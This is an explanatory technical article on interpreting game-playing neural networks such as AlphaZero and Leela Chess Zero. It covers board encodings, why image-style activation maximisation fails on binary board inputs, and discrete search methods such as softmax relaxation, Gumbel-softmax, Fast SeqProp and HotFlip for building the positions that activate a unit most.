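# Feature visualisation and activation analysis for neural networks that play games or read other non-image inputs

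## What do these methods show, and what does a game network receive as input?

A neural network computes its output through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers that govern each step, so nobody knows in advance what a given step responds to. Feature visualisation is a family of methods for finding inputs that make a chosen part of the network respond strongly. Activation analysis is the wider study of how the network's internal values vary from one input to the next. Researchers developed most of these methods on networks that classify photographs, and later applied them to networks that play chess, Go and other board games.

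In the 1950s, the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) begins its survey of the field with that experiment because researchers have the same aim with an artificial neuron, which is to find the stimulus that activates it most strongly. Artificial neurons are easier to study in that researchers can record all of them at once and calculate which small change to the stimulus would increase a neuron's activation.

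### Units, channels and layers

A unit is one computed value inside a network, and its activation is the number it takes for a given input. Units come in layers, each computed from the layer before. In a convolutional network, the design behind AlphaZero and many image classifiers, a layer slides a small learned filter across a grid. The units that share one filter form a channel. On a chessboard, a 3 × 3 filter gives each square a weighted sum of the values on that square and its eight neighbours in every channel of the previous layer. An activation map shows a channel's activations on the board, with one value per square.

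AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, is the standard example. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues examined a chess network with 20 layers of 256 channels each, or 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 units per layer. Each convolution reaches only one square further in every direction, so it takes seven convolutions to carry information from the a-file to the h-file. Units in the earliest layers can therefore respond only to local patterns.

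AlphaZero's layers also have residual connections, which means that a layer adds to the previous layer's values and does not start afresh. McGrath and colleagues write this as

z_l = ReLU( z_(l−1) + g_l(z_(l−1)) )

where z_l is the list of activations at layer l, g_l stands for two further convolutions, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Unit number 500 in layer 8 is thus unit number 500 in layer 7 plus a correction, and the two usually respond to similar inputs. Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, found the same kind of continuity in Leela Zero, an open-source Go program: channels there persist through the network in a readable form. This is a real convenience, because an analyst can follow one channel through the depth of the network.

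Many recent chess networks are transformers, the design also used in language models. They keep a separate list of numbers for each square, and their attention layers can combine the lists of any two squares in one step, however far apart the squares are. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a transformer version of Leela Chess Zero, the open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. This version has 15 layers and uses 768 numbers per square.

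### What activates a unit?

The obvious approach is to run many recorded inputs through the network and keep those with the highest activations. These dataset examples are real inputs and easy to collect, but they are ambiguous. If the top photographs for a channel all show a dog and a tennis ball, nobody can tell from them whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or the pair, as Molnar points out in *Learned Features*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning. Nguyen and colleagues add that the most informative input may be missing from the collection, and that the usual nine top examples may show only one of several things that activate the unit.

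The alternative is to construct the input. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced this in 2009 as activation maximisation. One freezes the trained network and searches for

x* = arg max over x of [ a(x) − R(x) ]

where a(x) is the unit's activation for input x and R(x) is a penalty that grows as x departs from what a natural input looks like. The search usually starts from random noise and climbs in small steps:

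x_(t+1) = x_t + ε₁ · ∂a/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x

The first derivative gives the change to each input number that raises the activation fastest, the second gives the change that raises the penalty fastest, and ε₁ and ε₂ are step sizes. Training a network uses derivatives in much the same way, but changes the weights instead of the input. The procedure needs only a network whose gradients can be computed, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes, so the formula is not limited to pictures. It guarantees only an input that small changes cannot improve, which may not be the best input overall.

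With photographs, nearly everything depends on R. Without the penalty, the optimisation produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing recognisable. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) sorts the remedies tried by then into three families. The first penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at every step, but this also blurs genuine edges. The second shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The third restricts the search to images generated by another network that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic results, but it can be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the image-generating network.

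Their own recipe combined the second remedy with a change of coordinates. They described the image by its spatial frequencies and by uncorrelated colour axes, which discourages fine noise. They then took 2,560 steps, and at each one they padded the image, moved it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by at most 5 per cent, rotated it by at most 5 degrees, moved it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. On GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, this produced the textures, eyes and animal faces that made the method famous.

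A case from Olah and colleagues shows why a single constructed image is not enough to tell what a unit responds to. The image for one unit suggested the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward curves. They then constructed several images at once, with an added term that rewarded differences among them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one curved upwards, but all of them showed fur. The dataset examples were consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture happened to resemble a dog's coat.

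The experimenter also has to choose what to maximise. The target can be one unit at one position, such as a filter's activation at e4 on a chessboard, or the sum over a whole channel, in which case the pattern may appear anywhere on the board.

These methods rely on properties of photographs that chess positions don't share. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after it is shifted by three pixels, but shifting all the pieces on a chessboard by one square produces a different position, and often an illegal one.

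Attribution methods estimate which parts of a particular input were responsible for the network's output, whereas activation maximisation describes a unit in general. A simple attribution method removes one part of the input at a time and measures how much the output changes. In chess, this could mean removing each piece in turn and colouring its square by the size of the change, which produces a saliency map.

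### Units with several meanings

A unit often responds to several unrelated things, although both ways of studying it assume that it responds to one. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Olah and colleagues show one in GoogLeNet that responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars. The usual explanation, known as superposition, is that a network has more features to represent than units, so it spreads each feature over many units and each unit responds to several features. An activation map of a polysemantic unit is hard to read because the same high value on a square can have unrelated causes in two positions.

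Molnar reports an experiment in which Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared channels in image networks with photographs that people had labelled region by region. In one late layer of the classifier VGG, 193 of 512 channels matched no human concept, even though a match only required the channel's active area and the labelled area to overlap by more than 4 per cent of their combined extent. Some of the 193 may respond to something regular for which the data had no label. Bau and colleagues also replaced a layer's 256 channels with rotated mixtures of them, which left the network's performance unchanged, and found fewer matches afterwards. Single units are therefore a better place to look for features than arbitrary combinations, but a unit does not always correspond to a recognisable feature.

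Non-negative matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders analyse a whole layer together. They break its activations into a smaller or larger set of recurring patterns, without using predefined human concepts. Probing instead starts with a concept that a person has defined and tests whether a simple model can recover it from the activations.

McGrath and colleagues give the clearest chess version. A concept is any function c(x) that assigns a number to a position, for instance 1 if the side to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. They ran the network on positions from human games, stored the activations z of one layer, and fitted weights w and a constant b so that

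w · z + b ≈ c(x)

with a logistic curve around the left side for yes-or-no concepts. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. A penalty on the weights pushed the probe to rely on few units.

High accuracy alone would prove little, because the bishops are already in the input and no layer can add information about the position that the input lacks. McGrath and colleagues therefore fitted the same probe to the raw input, and also trained it to predict random numbers in place of a concept. If the probe does better on a layer than on the raw input, the network has put the concept into a form that a weighted sum can pick up. This doesn't show that the network uses the concept, and McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

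### Turning a position into numbers

An image classifier typically receives a photograph as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. AlphaZero receives a chess position as a taller stack of grids, called input planes, each of which encodes one fact. According to McGrath and colleagues, the stack has 8 × 8 × (14h + 7) entries, where h is the number of positions included, counting the current one. Each position takes 14 planes: six for the mover's types of piece, six for the opponent's and two for repetitions. The other seven planes record the side to move, four castling rights and two counters. The current position alone takes 21 planes, and the usual h = 8 brings the total to 119 planes, or 7,616 numbers.

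In an endgame with White's king on e1, a white pawn on e4, Black's king on e8 and White to move, the planes for h = 1 are as follows.

| Plane | Fact encoded | Contents here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mover's king | 1 at e1, 0 elsewhere |
| 2–5 | Mover's queens, rooks, bishops, knights | all 0 |
| 6 | Mover's pawns | 1 at e4, 0 elsewhere |
| 7 | Opponent's king | 1 at e8, 0 elsewhere |
| 8–12 | Opponent's other pieces | all 0 |
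| 13–14 | Repetitions of the position | one value per plane, the same on all squares |
| 15 | Side to move | one value on all squares |
| 16–19 | Castling rights | all 0 |
| 20–21 | Moves since the last irreversible one; total moves | one scaled number per plane, on all squares |

In this position, three of the 768 entries in the twelve piece planes are 1, compared with 32 in the starting position. A small step along a gradient is harmless in a photograph, but here it would give fractional values to entries that must be 0 or 1.

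The encoder also turns the board to face the side to move, which means rotating it 180 degrees for Black. If Black were to move in this endgame, Black's king would go into plane 1 at d1, White's king into plane 7 at d8 and the white pawn into plane 12 at d5. Anyone who draws activations on a diagram has to undo this rotation first, or the activations will appear on the wrong squares.

Go needs fewer planes because all stones are alike. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists 17 planes of 19 × 19 for AlphaZero, with two for the stones in each of eight positions and one for the player's colour. Leela Zero has 18 because it gives each colour its own side-to-move plane. AlphaZero's shogi input has 362, partly because captured pieces can return to the board, so the encoding must count them.

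Chess transformers divide the same stack of planes by square. According to its documentation, Leela Chess Zero has 112 planes of 8 × 8, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how its transformer version regroups them into 64 lists of 112 numbers, one list (or token) per square. To each list it appends 64 numbers that mark which squares some piece could reach from there in one move on an empty board. For e4, the entry for g5 is 1 because a knight could make the jump, and the entry for f7 is 0. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) also uses one token per square, with 12 entries for each position in the history. For the current position in the endgame above, the token for e4 would have a single 1, in the slot for a white pawn, and 61 of the 64 tokens would contain only zeros. Using one token per square helps interpretation because each token's activations belong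 to a known square.

The earlier positions in the input complicate experiments, because a researcher who removes a bishop from the current board must decide whether to remove it from the seven previous boards too. Jenner and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning Leela to use only the current position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reuses that version and reports that it performs as well as the original.

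Other networks receive text. One design that Monroe and colleagues compare with their own turns a standard one-line description of the position into 77 tokens. For the endgame above, that line is "4k3/8/8/8/4P3/8/8/4K3 w - - 0 1", in which the digits before the "w" count empty squares. ALLIE, a network that predicts human moves, receives only the list of moves played so far. No part of that list specifies where a piece stands. To give ALLIE our three-piece endgame, an experimenter must supply a whole game that leads there, including 29 captures.

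### Policy, value and the missing search

The layers described so far form the body of a game network. Two smaller parts, the heads, turn the body's last activations into outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each move. In AlphaZero's chess network, its output is an 8 × 8 × 73 stack with 4,672 entries. Each position on the 8 × 8 grid is the square a piece leaves, and each of the 73 planes is a way of leaving it: 56 for straight and diagonal moves of one to seven squares, eight for knight moves and nine for promotions to a piece other than a queen. For example, moving a pawn from e4 to e5 is the entry at e4 in the plane for "one square forward". The program sets the entries for illegal moves to zero. Chessformer instead scores each pair of starting and destination squares in a 64 × 64 table and handles promotions separately.

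The value head predicts the game's result. AlphaZero's value head outputs one number, the expected score from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), while Chessformer's gives separate predictions for a win, a draw and a loss.

In a real game, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search rather than just playing the move with the highest probability from the policy head. The search tries out sequences of moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. According to Silver and colleagues, each simulation tends to select moves with a high policy probability, a high average value so far and few previous visits. AlphaZero then chooses a move based on how often the search visited each one. In training it used 800 simulations per move.

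The studies of chess networks by McGrath and colleagues and by Jenner and colleagues examine the network without the search. McGrath and colleagues liken the network alone to the intuitive side of chess. It still plays well without search, partly because it was trained to match the distribution of moves that the search produced. Monroe and colleagues had a Leela network with 191 million parameters play its top policy move, with one evaluation per position and no search, and it solved 93.5 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. But the full program can reject the network's first choice after searching, so explaining why the policy head favours a move does not by itself explain the move the program plays.

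## Why do methods made for photographs fail on board positions?

Activation maximisation needs only a gradient, which a chess network has, so a researcher could run the method used for photographs on AlphaZero unchanged. The search would return a stack of numbers that strongly activates the chosen unit, but the stack would almost never be a chess position. This is partly because of how the input encodes a position and partly because of the game itself.

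### Values between 0 and 1

McGrath and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's input is binary except for a move counter, so the network was trained only on inputs at the corners of a cube with thousands of dimensions. Gradient ascent moves the input into the interior of that cube. They therefore measured how activations and pieces vary together over recorded positions instead of using gradients.

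A small made-up unit shows what can go wrong. Let x be the input entry for a bishop on c4, and suppose the unit computes

a(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a(x) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The unit's activation is 0 on every real input, with or without the bishop. A search that starts from random noise still climbs to x = 0.5 from either side, and the analyst concludes that the unit detects a bishop on c4. Rounding the result doesn't help, because 0 and 1 both give an activation of 0. The gradient is also misleading at a real position. With the bishop on the board, the slope of −1 implies that removing the bishop will raise the activation by 1, but the activation stays at 0.

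Training doesn't prevent this, because it adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training inputs, and none of those contains half a bishop. The network's response to half a bishop is a by-product of what it learned from those inputs. A real unit also depends on many entries at once. A search can put a tenth of a rook on each of the 64 squares, for a total of 6.4 rooks with no whole rook on any square. Attribution methods that pass through fractional positions have the same problem.

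Methods made for photographs also fail on planes that hold one value for the whole board. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess network with 52 planes, of which 40 are binary and 12 hold unnormalised numbers. Each flag or whole-board number is repeated on all 64 squares. Gradient ascent treats the 64 copies as separate numbers, so it can return a flag that is 0.9 on one square and 0.2 on the next. A step size that suits the binary planes may also be far too small for the unnormalised ones.

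### Few codes are legal positions

Even if the search were limited to zeros and ones, nearly all the inputs it could return would be impossible positions. Connect Four is small enough for exact counts. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns of six cells, and the first to line up four discs wins. If each cell has one entry for "empty" and one for each player's disc, the input has 126 binary entries.

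| Inputs allowed | Number |
|---|---|
| Any setting of the 126 entries | 2^126 ≈ 8.5 × 10^37 |
| Exactly one 1 among the three entries of each cell | 3^42 ≈ 1.1 × 10^20 |
| Also, no disc floats above an empty cell | 127^7 ≈ 5.3 × 10^14 |
| Positions that legal play can reach | 4,531,985,219,092 |

The second figure comes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Connect Four / Intro to A.I. and Board Representation*, which calls it a "very crude upper bound" on the number of positions. The third comes from counting one column at a time. A column with k discs has 2^k possible colourings, and these sum to 127 for k = 0 to 6. The last comes from Edelkamp and Kissmann (2011), in *On the Complexity of BDDs for State Space Search*, who report that a program handling whole sets of positions at once found it in about 15 hours. Tromp gives the same number from a separate computation in *John's Connect Four Playground*,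 and Böck (2025) confirmed it in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*.

Legal play can reach about one in 24 million of the one-hot boards and about one in 2 × 10^25 of the binary inputs. Gravity alone cuts the number of one-hot boards by a factor of roughly 200,000. Alternating turns and stopping play at a win cut it by a further factor of about 120.

The rules of Go exclude far less. A Go position is legal if every connected group of stones has a liberty, which is an empty point next to it. Tromp, in *The Number of Legal Go Positions*, found that about 1.2 per cent of all possible arrangements on a 19 × 19 board are legal. But a typical legal board has black stones, white stones and empty points scattered at random, and no sensible game would lead to it. Such a board is off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike anything in the training data.

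Some Go programs also compute extra facts for their networks, and these must agree with the stones on the board. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) lists 18 binary entries per point for the program KataGo. These include entries for the stones of each colour, for stones with one, two or three liberties, and for stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, a chain of repeated capture threats. Gradient ascent can switch on the entry for "stone with one liberty" at a point where there is no stone.

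Legality matters more for deeper units. A first-layer unit at e4 receives values only from the nine squares between d3 and f5, so only the pattern on those squares has to be one that occurs in games. Whether the rest of the board contains two kings or none does not affect the unit. Deeper units depend on more of the board, so the legality of the whole position matters for them.

### Blurring, shifting and rotating a position

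Image researchers suppress noise by penalising roughness and by transforming the picture slightly at each optimisation step. Reducing roughness on a chessboard with a blur that averages each square with its eight neighbours would turn a bishop on e4 into a ninth of a bishop on each of the nine squares from d3 to f5. Four of those squares are dark, and a bishop on e4 can never reach a dark square.

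Penalising differences between neighbouring squares has an equally arbitrary effect. Away from the edge, a single pawn differs from four neighbours, which adds 4 to the penalty. Three pawns side by side on c3, d3 and e3 add 8, while three in a diagonal chain on c3, d4 and e5 add 12. The penalty thus favours the side-by-side pawns for reasons unrelated to chess. In Go, a group is safe from capture if it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes. Each one-point eye inside a solid group adds 4 to the penalty, and a blur partly fills it in, so both remedies tend to remove the eyes that keep the group alive.

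The change to spatial frequencies loses its justification too. According to *Feature Visualization*, it separates an image into independent components as long as neighbouring pixels are related in the same way everywhere. On a chessboard, the relation between f1 and g1, where a rook and king stand after White castles kingside, differs from the relation between f5 and g5. The same article attributes part of the noise in visualisations from photograph networks to layers that shrink the grid. AlphaZero's hidden layers all keep the 8 × 8 shape, so they don't produce this noise and a blur has less to remove.

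Jitter shifts the input at random, and it relies on the content meaning the same thing wherever it appears. Silver and colleagues note that this holds for the rules of Go but not for those of chess, where pawns may advance two squares only from their starting rank and promote on the last one. If we shift a chess position up one square, a white pawn on e2 loses its double step, one on e7 lands on e8, where no pawn can stand, and everything on the eighth rank drops off the board.

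In Go, shifting a position is harmless only away from the edges, because a lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in the corner. Some input planes must also stay fixed. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) explains that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, received constant planes of ones and zeros so that the network could recognise the size of the board. Shifting every input plane would move the plane of ones too, and so move the apparent edge of the board.

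Rotating a board by 5 degrees or scaling it by 5 per cent puts pieces between squares, and resampling them onto the grid creates fractions again. A quarter turn keeps every piece whole, but in chess it would make pawns advance sideways. Mirroring a chess position left to right gives an equivalent position only when neither side can still castle. In Go, all eight combinations of rotation and reflection give equivalent positions. AlphaGo Zero used them to enlarge its training data, but its successor, AlphaZero, did not. A unit in AlphaZero's Go network may therefore respond to a corner pattern in only one orientation, and a search that requires it to respond to every rotation would miss what the unit does.

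### One pawn can reverse the result

In one chess position, White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and Black has a king on g8, a queen on b2 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's move, and moving the rook to e8 gives checkmate because Black's own pawns trap the king. If the h7 pawn is on h6 instead, the king can escape to h7, so there is no mate, and Black is winning with a queen against a rook. Moving the pawn changes only two of the 768 entries for the current position's pieces.

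Such a small edit to a photograph rarely changes the right answer. If a classifier changes its label because of a few pixels, researchers call the picture an adversarial example and count the change as an error. Transformation robustness relies on the same assumption, because it discards patterns that activate a unit only when every detail is in place. In chess, the details can decide the game, and a network that values the two positions above almost equally is wrong about one of them. The decisive piece can also be far away. As Silver and colleagues mention, a queen can cross the board in one move or give checkmate from the far side. A penalty that compares only neighbouring squares therefore misses much of what makes a position coherent.

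This sensitivity matters most for the value head and for late layers that feed it. A unit that only detects a pawn on h7 changes in an obvious way when the pawn moves.

### Seeing a pattern on a board

Even with a perfect method, the analyst would still have to interpret the position it produced. Almost anyone can recognise a dog's ear in a constructed image, but someone who doesn't play chess won't recognise a pinned knight. Comparing several positions is harder still, because their shared feature may be a relation between pieces that stand on different squares each time.

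*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports this problem for Othello, a game in which players flip each other's discs. Patterns were hard to see directly in a display of the 64 boards that activated a feature most, and the paper calls such displays "very prone to interpretability illusions". It instead computes statistics over the 2,048 most activating boards out of 1.2 million, such as how often each square was a legal move and which player tended to occupy it. One feature turned out to indicate that the current move was f1 (column f, row 1). Such averages make a fixed square stand out, but they blur relations that can occur anywhere on the board.

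Knowing the game also leads people to expect certain patterns. A strong player who looks for forks will find them in many positions, whether or not the unit responds to forks.

### Failure on a video game

Gradient-based visualisation can also fail when inputs aren't binary. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a figure jumps over saws and enemies to reach a coin. The network receives a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels. They optimised images, starting from noise, to maximise the activations of neurons in this network and in GoogLeNet. The first layers of both networks gave similar images. In a later layer, GoogLeNet produced the usual textures and shapes, while the CoinRun network produced only "featureless clouds of color".

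They then tried more and less jitter, a penalty on extreme colours and several other quantities to maximise. They also retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated graphics, and on images with added noise. None of this noticeably improved the pictures. They attribute the failure to how little vision CoinRun requires. In their account, a few pixels are enough to tell a coin from a saw, and a detector for those pixels works on images from the game but behaves unpredictably on the images that gradient ascent constructs.

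Their remedy was to run a few thousand recorded frames through the network. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce one layer's channels to a few recurring patterns, then displayed the patches of the game where each pattern was strongest. This gave recognisable detectors for coins, saws, enemies and the ends of platforms. They also searched for the strongest frame at each screen position separately, because the game always draws the figure in the centre and its speed in the top left corner. The coin detector also responded to the speed display. A channel in a chess network could similarly have one meaning on the back rank and another in the centre.

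To test the saw detector, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights so that later layers no longer received its output. The share of levels lost to saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while losses from other causes hardly changed. But when they made the saws invisible to the original network, it lost 32.20 per cent of levels to them. The network therefore had other ways of detecting saws, which the display had not shown.

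Recorded frames don't resolve the ambiguity of the dog and the tennis ball. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, describes simulating the game inside a neural network so that researchers can still use gradients to study the agent's behaviour there.

### Does varied training make features readable?

Hilton and colleagues found readable features only in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, the one that locates objects. CoinRun generates a random layout of objects for each level but uses only a small set of graphics for them. This led them to the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network usually develops readable features of a given kind, such as detectors for whole objects, if and only if its training data vary enough in that respect. They reason that people can read a feature only if it is fairly general, and that a network trained on data with little variety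 can succeed by memorising.

They tested this by training networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two for each number. Two researchers then rated how many of each network's features made sense. These are the averages:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
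| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The overall rise in readability is large, but the ratings are rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 per cent of the features readable and the other 8.75 per cent. The researchers could partly guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, performance on unseen levels improved while readability did not. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

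Chess resembles CoinRun in that the arrangements of pieces vary enormously while the basic elements stay the same. A bishop on c4, for example, is always a 1 in the same place in the input. If the hypothesis also holds for chess, a chess network should have readable features even though gradient-based pictures of them fail. This prediction extrapolates from pixel inputs, and Hilton and colleagues list non-visual inputs among their open questions.

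Later studies of game-playing networks are relevant to the idea but don't test it directly. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examined a network that plays a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Single channels already represented all the readable features that sparse autoencoders found, usually as well as or better than the autoencoders did. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an agent without such specialised channels, and sparse autoencoders found no specialised features in it either. A direct test would vary the diversity of the training data while keeping the network the same, which neither study did.

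### Gradients as a shortlist

There is still a use for gradients on boards, provided that the researcher treats them as suggestions. At a real position, one gradient calculation estimates the effect of every single-square change. Replacing one piece with another on the same square turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimate is

Δa ≈ ∂a/∂x_new − ∂a/∂x_old

and for an empty square the corresponding term drops out. A square can be empty or hold any of twelve kinds of piece, which gives 64 × 12 = 768 possible changes. The researcher can take the twenty with the highest estimates, discard any that produce an illegal position, and run the network on the rest. In the ReLU example, removing the bishop would make the shortlist with a predicted gain of 1 and fail the check with a measured gain of 0.

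The check catches false alarms, but it misses changes that have an effect when the gradient predicts none. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x − 0.5), where x is 1 if the bishop is present and 0 if it is absent. When the bishop is absent, the slope is 0, so the gradient predicts no effect, yet adding the bishop raises the activation to 0.5. The researcher can avoid missing single changes like this by trying all 768, which takes about as many evaluations as the 800 simulations AlphaZero ran for each move in training.

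Changing two squares at once gives 290,304 possibilities, so using the gradient to shortlist changes would save much more work than it does for single squares. The shortlist would also be less reliable, because the gradient adds up separate effects and ignores combinations. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x + y − 1), where x and y are each 1 if a particular piece is present and 0 if it is absent. The unit responds only when both pieces are present. When both are absent, the gradient is 0 for each input, and adding either piece alone changes nothing. To find such a combination, a researcher needs a search that changes several pieces together, or a recorded game in which both pieces appear on the board at once.

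## How can one construct the input that activates a unit most?

A search for the board position that activates a unit most has to end with each square either empty or holding one whole piece. Researchers who design DNA sequences or study language models have the same problem, because DNA and text are also encoded as one-hot vectors. Most methods that suit a board come from those two fields.

### Optimising a mixture of pieces

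Killoran, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Generating and designing DNA with deep generative models*, wanted DNA sequences that a network would score highly. Each position in a sequence holds one of four letters, so the code has four entries per position. Instead of changing those entries directly, they optimised a separate table of unrestricted numbers z, and a function called softmax turned it into shares:

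x_ij = exp(z_ij) / Σ_k exp(z_ik)

where i is the position and j one of its possible letters. The shares at each position are positive and add up to 1. On a chessboard, i would run over 64 squares and j over 13 possible contents, namely the twelve kinds of piece and "empty". The researcher then optimises 832 numbers and feeds the 768 shares that belong to pieces into the network.

Connect Four gives a smaller example. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes a network that receives the board as 6 × 7 × 2 binary numbers, so that an empty cell is a pair of zeros. If a cell's z-values are 2 for the mover's disc, 0 for the opponent's disc and 0 for empty, the shares are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the network receives 0.79 and 0.11. The whole procedure is:

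1. Fill z with small random numbers and compute the shares.
2. Run the network on the shares and compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to z.
3. Take a small step along the gradient, and repeat until the activation stops rising.
4. On each square, keep only the content with the largest share.
5. Run the network on this rounded board and record the activation.

The last step matters because the activation reached in step 3 is the unit's response to a mixture. For the made-up unit that responds only to half a bishop, the softmax search would still settle on a bishop share of 0.5, but the activation measured in step 5 would be 0.

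In chess, softmax guarantees that each square is either empty or holds one piece after rounding, but it doesn't stop the search from placing two white kings. A penalty such as (sum of the white-king shares − 1)² can discourage this. Hex requires fewer constraints because players take turns placing stones that never move or disappear. A position is therefore reachable if the stone counts fit alternating turns and neither side has completed a winning chain.

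Linder and Seelig identify two weaknesses of the method in *Fast activation maximization for molecular sequence design* (2021). First, the gradient shrinks as the search settles. The derivative of a share x with respect to its own z is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at a share of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.99, so an early choice of piece is hard to undo. Second, some of the DNA networks they tested gave misleading scores for fractional mixtures.

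### Gumbel noise and sampled boards

The Gumbel-softmax variant pushes the mixture towards whole pieces during the search. It computes

p' = softmax[ (log p + g) / τ ], with g = −log(−log u)

where p is the list of shares on one square, u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 for each possible content, and τ is called the temperature. Choosing the largest entry of p' amounts to drawing a content at random with probabilities p. Suppose the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the noise happens to be −0.2, 1.1 and 0.3. At τ = 1 the result is 0.32, 0.59 and 0.09. At τ = 0.1 it is 0.002, 0.998 and 0.000, which is almost a whole piece. The search starts with a high temperature and lowers it slowly.

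Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tested this on a small network with two parts, one predicting the next word of an image caption and the other predicting visual features of the scene. For 160 randomly chosen neurons, they constructed five-word inputs and compared them with the best five-word sequences in the captions. Plain softmax did worse than searching the captions, but the Gumbel variant did better, and the difference was highly significant in both parts of the network. Optimising the word vectors directly also failed, producing vectors with an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, where 1 would mean the same direction.

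These results come from a small, old network. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports that later attempts to use Gumbel-softmax on BERT, a larger language model, did not succeed. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) instead dropped the requirement that the optimised input consist of whole words. That approach is of little use for board games, where the aim is to produce a position one can draw.

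Linder and Seelig's solution is to give the network only whole letters. At each step, their program draws one letter per position according to the shares and runs the network on the resulting sequence. A random draw has no derivative, so the program uses the derivative of the softmax instead, which is called straight-through estimation. It also rescales z at every step to keep the shares from drifting to the extremes, where the gradient fades.

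They compared this method, Fast SeqProp, with the older ones on five networks that predict properties of DNA and RNA. It came within 1 to 5 per cent of its best result after 2,000 updates, while the softmax method and an earlier sampling method without rescaling had not converged after 20,000. On three of the five networks, it needed about a hundredth of the updates to match or beat them. *Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements* applies the method, with 300 steps and 20 sampled sequences per step. After the last step, the program draws 20 more sequences and keeps the best one if its predicted score reaches a threshold.

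Sampling should also work for boards, but each square is drawn independently. Even if every square has a 95 per cent chance of getting the intended content, all 64 are right in only about 4 per cent of samples. Most boards given to the network during the search will therefore contain a stray piece, and some will be illegal positions.

### Swapping one piece at a time

A search can also start from a complete position and change one square at a time, using gradients to shortlist the changes to try. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) developed this approach in *HotFlip* to fool text classifiers.

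In the following made-up unit, the gradient gets even the sign of a change wrong. Let n be 1 if there is a white knight on e5 and b be 1 if there is a white bishop there, and suppose

a = 1.3 + 1.5b − 0.3n − 4 · ReLU(b − 0.5)

With the knight on e5, a = 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0. The derivative with respect to b is 1.5, because the last term is inactive, and the derivative with respect to n is −0.3. The estimated gain from replacing the knight with a bishop is therefore 1.5 − (−0.3) = +1.8. Running the network on the new position gives a = 1.3 + 1.5 − 2.0 = 0.8, so the true change is −0.2. The estimate was wrong because the swap activated the last term, which had not affected the gradient before. If another swap has an estimated gain of only +0.6 but a measured gain of +0.5, the search should choose that swap.

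HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts at once, to find swaps that work together. With ten chess positions and six rounds of swaps, the search computes gradients for at most 60 positions. Trying all 768 single-square changes to each position would take up to 46,080 evaluations. Running the network on the 20 changes with the best estimates for each position adds at most 1,200 evaluations to the search. The beam can also keep a position whose first change brings no gain, in case a second change does.

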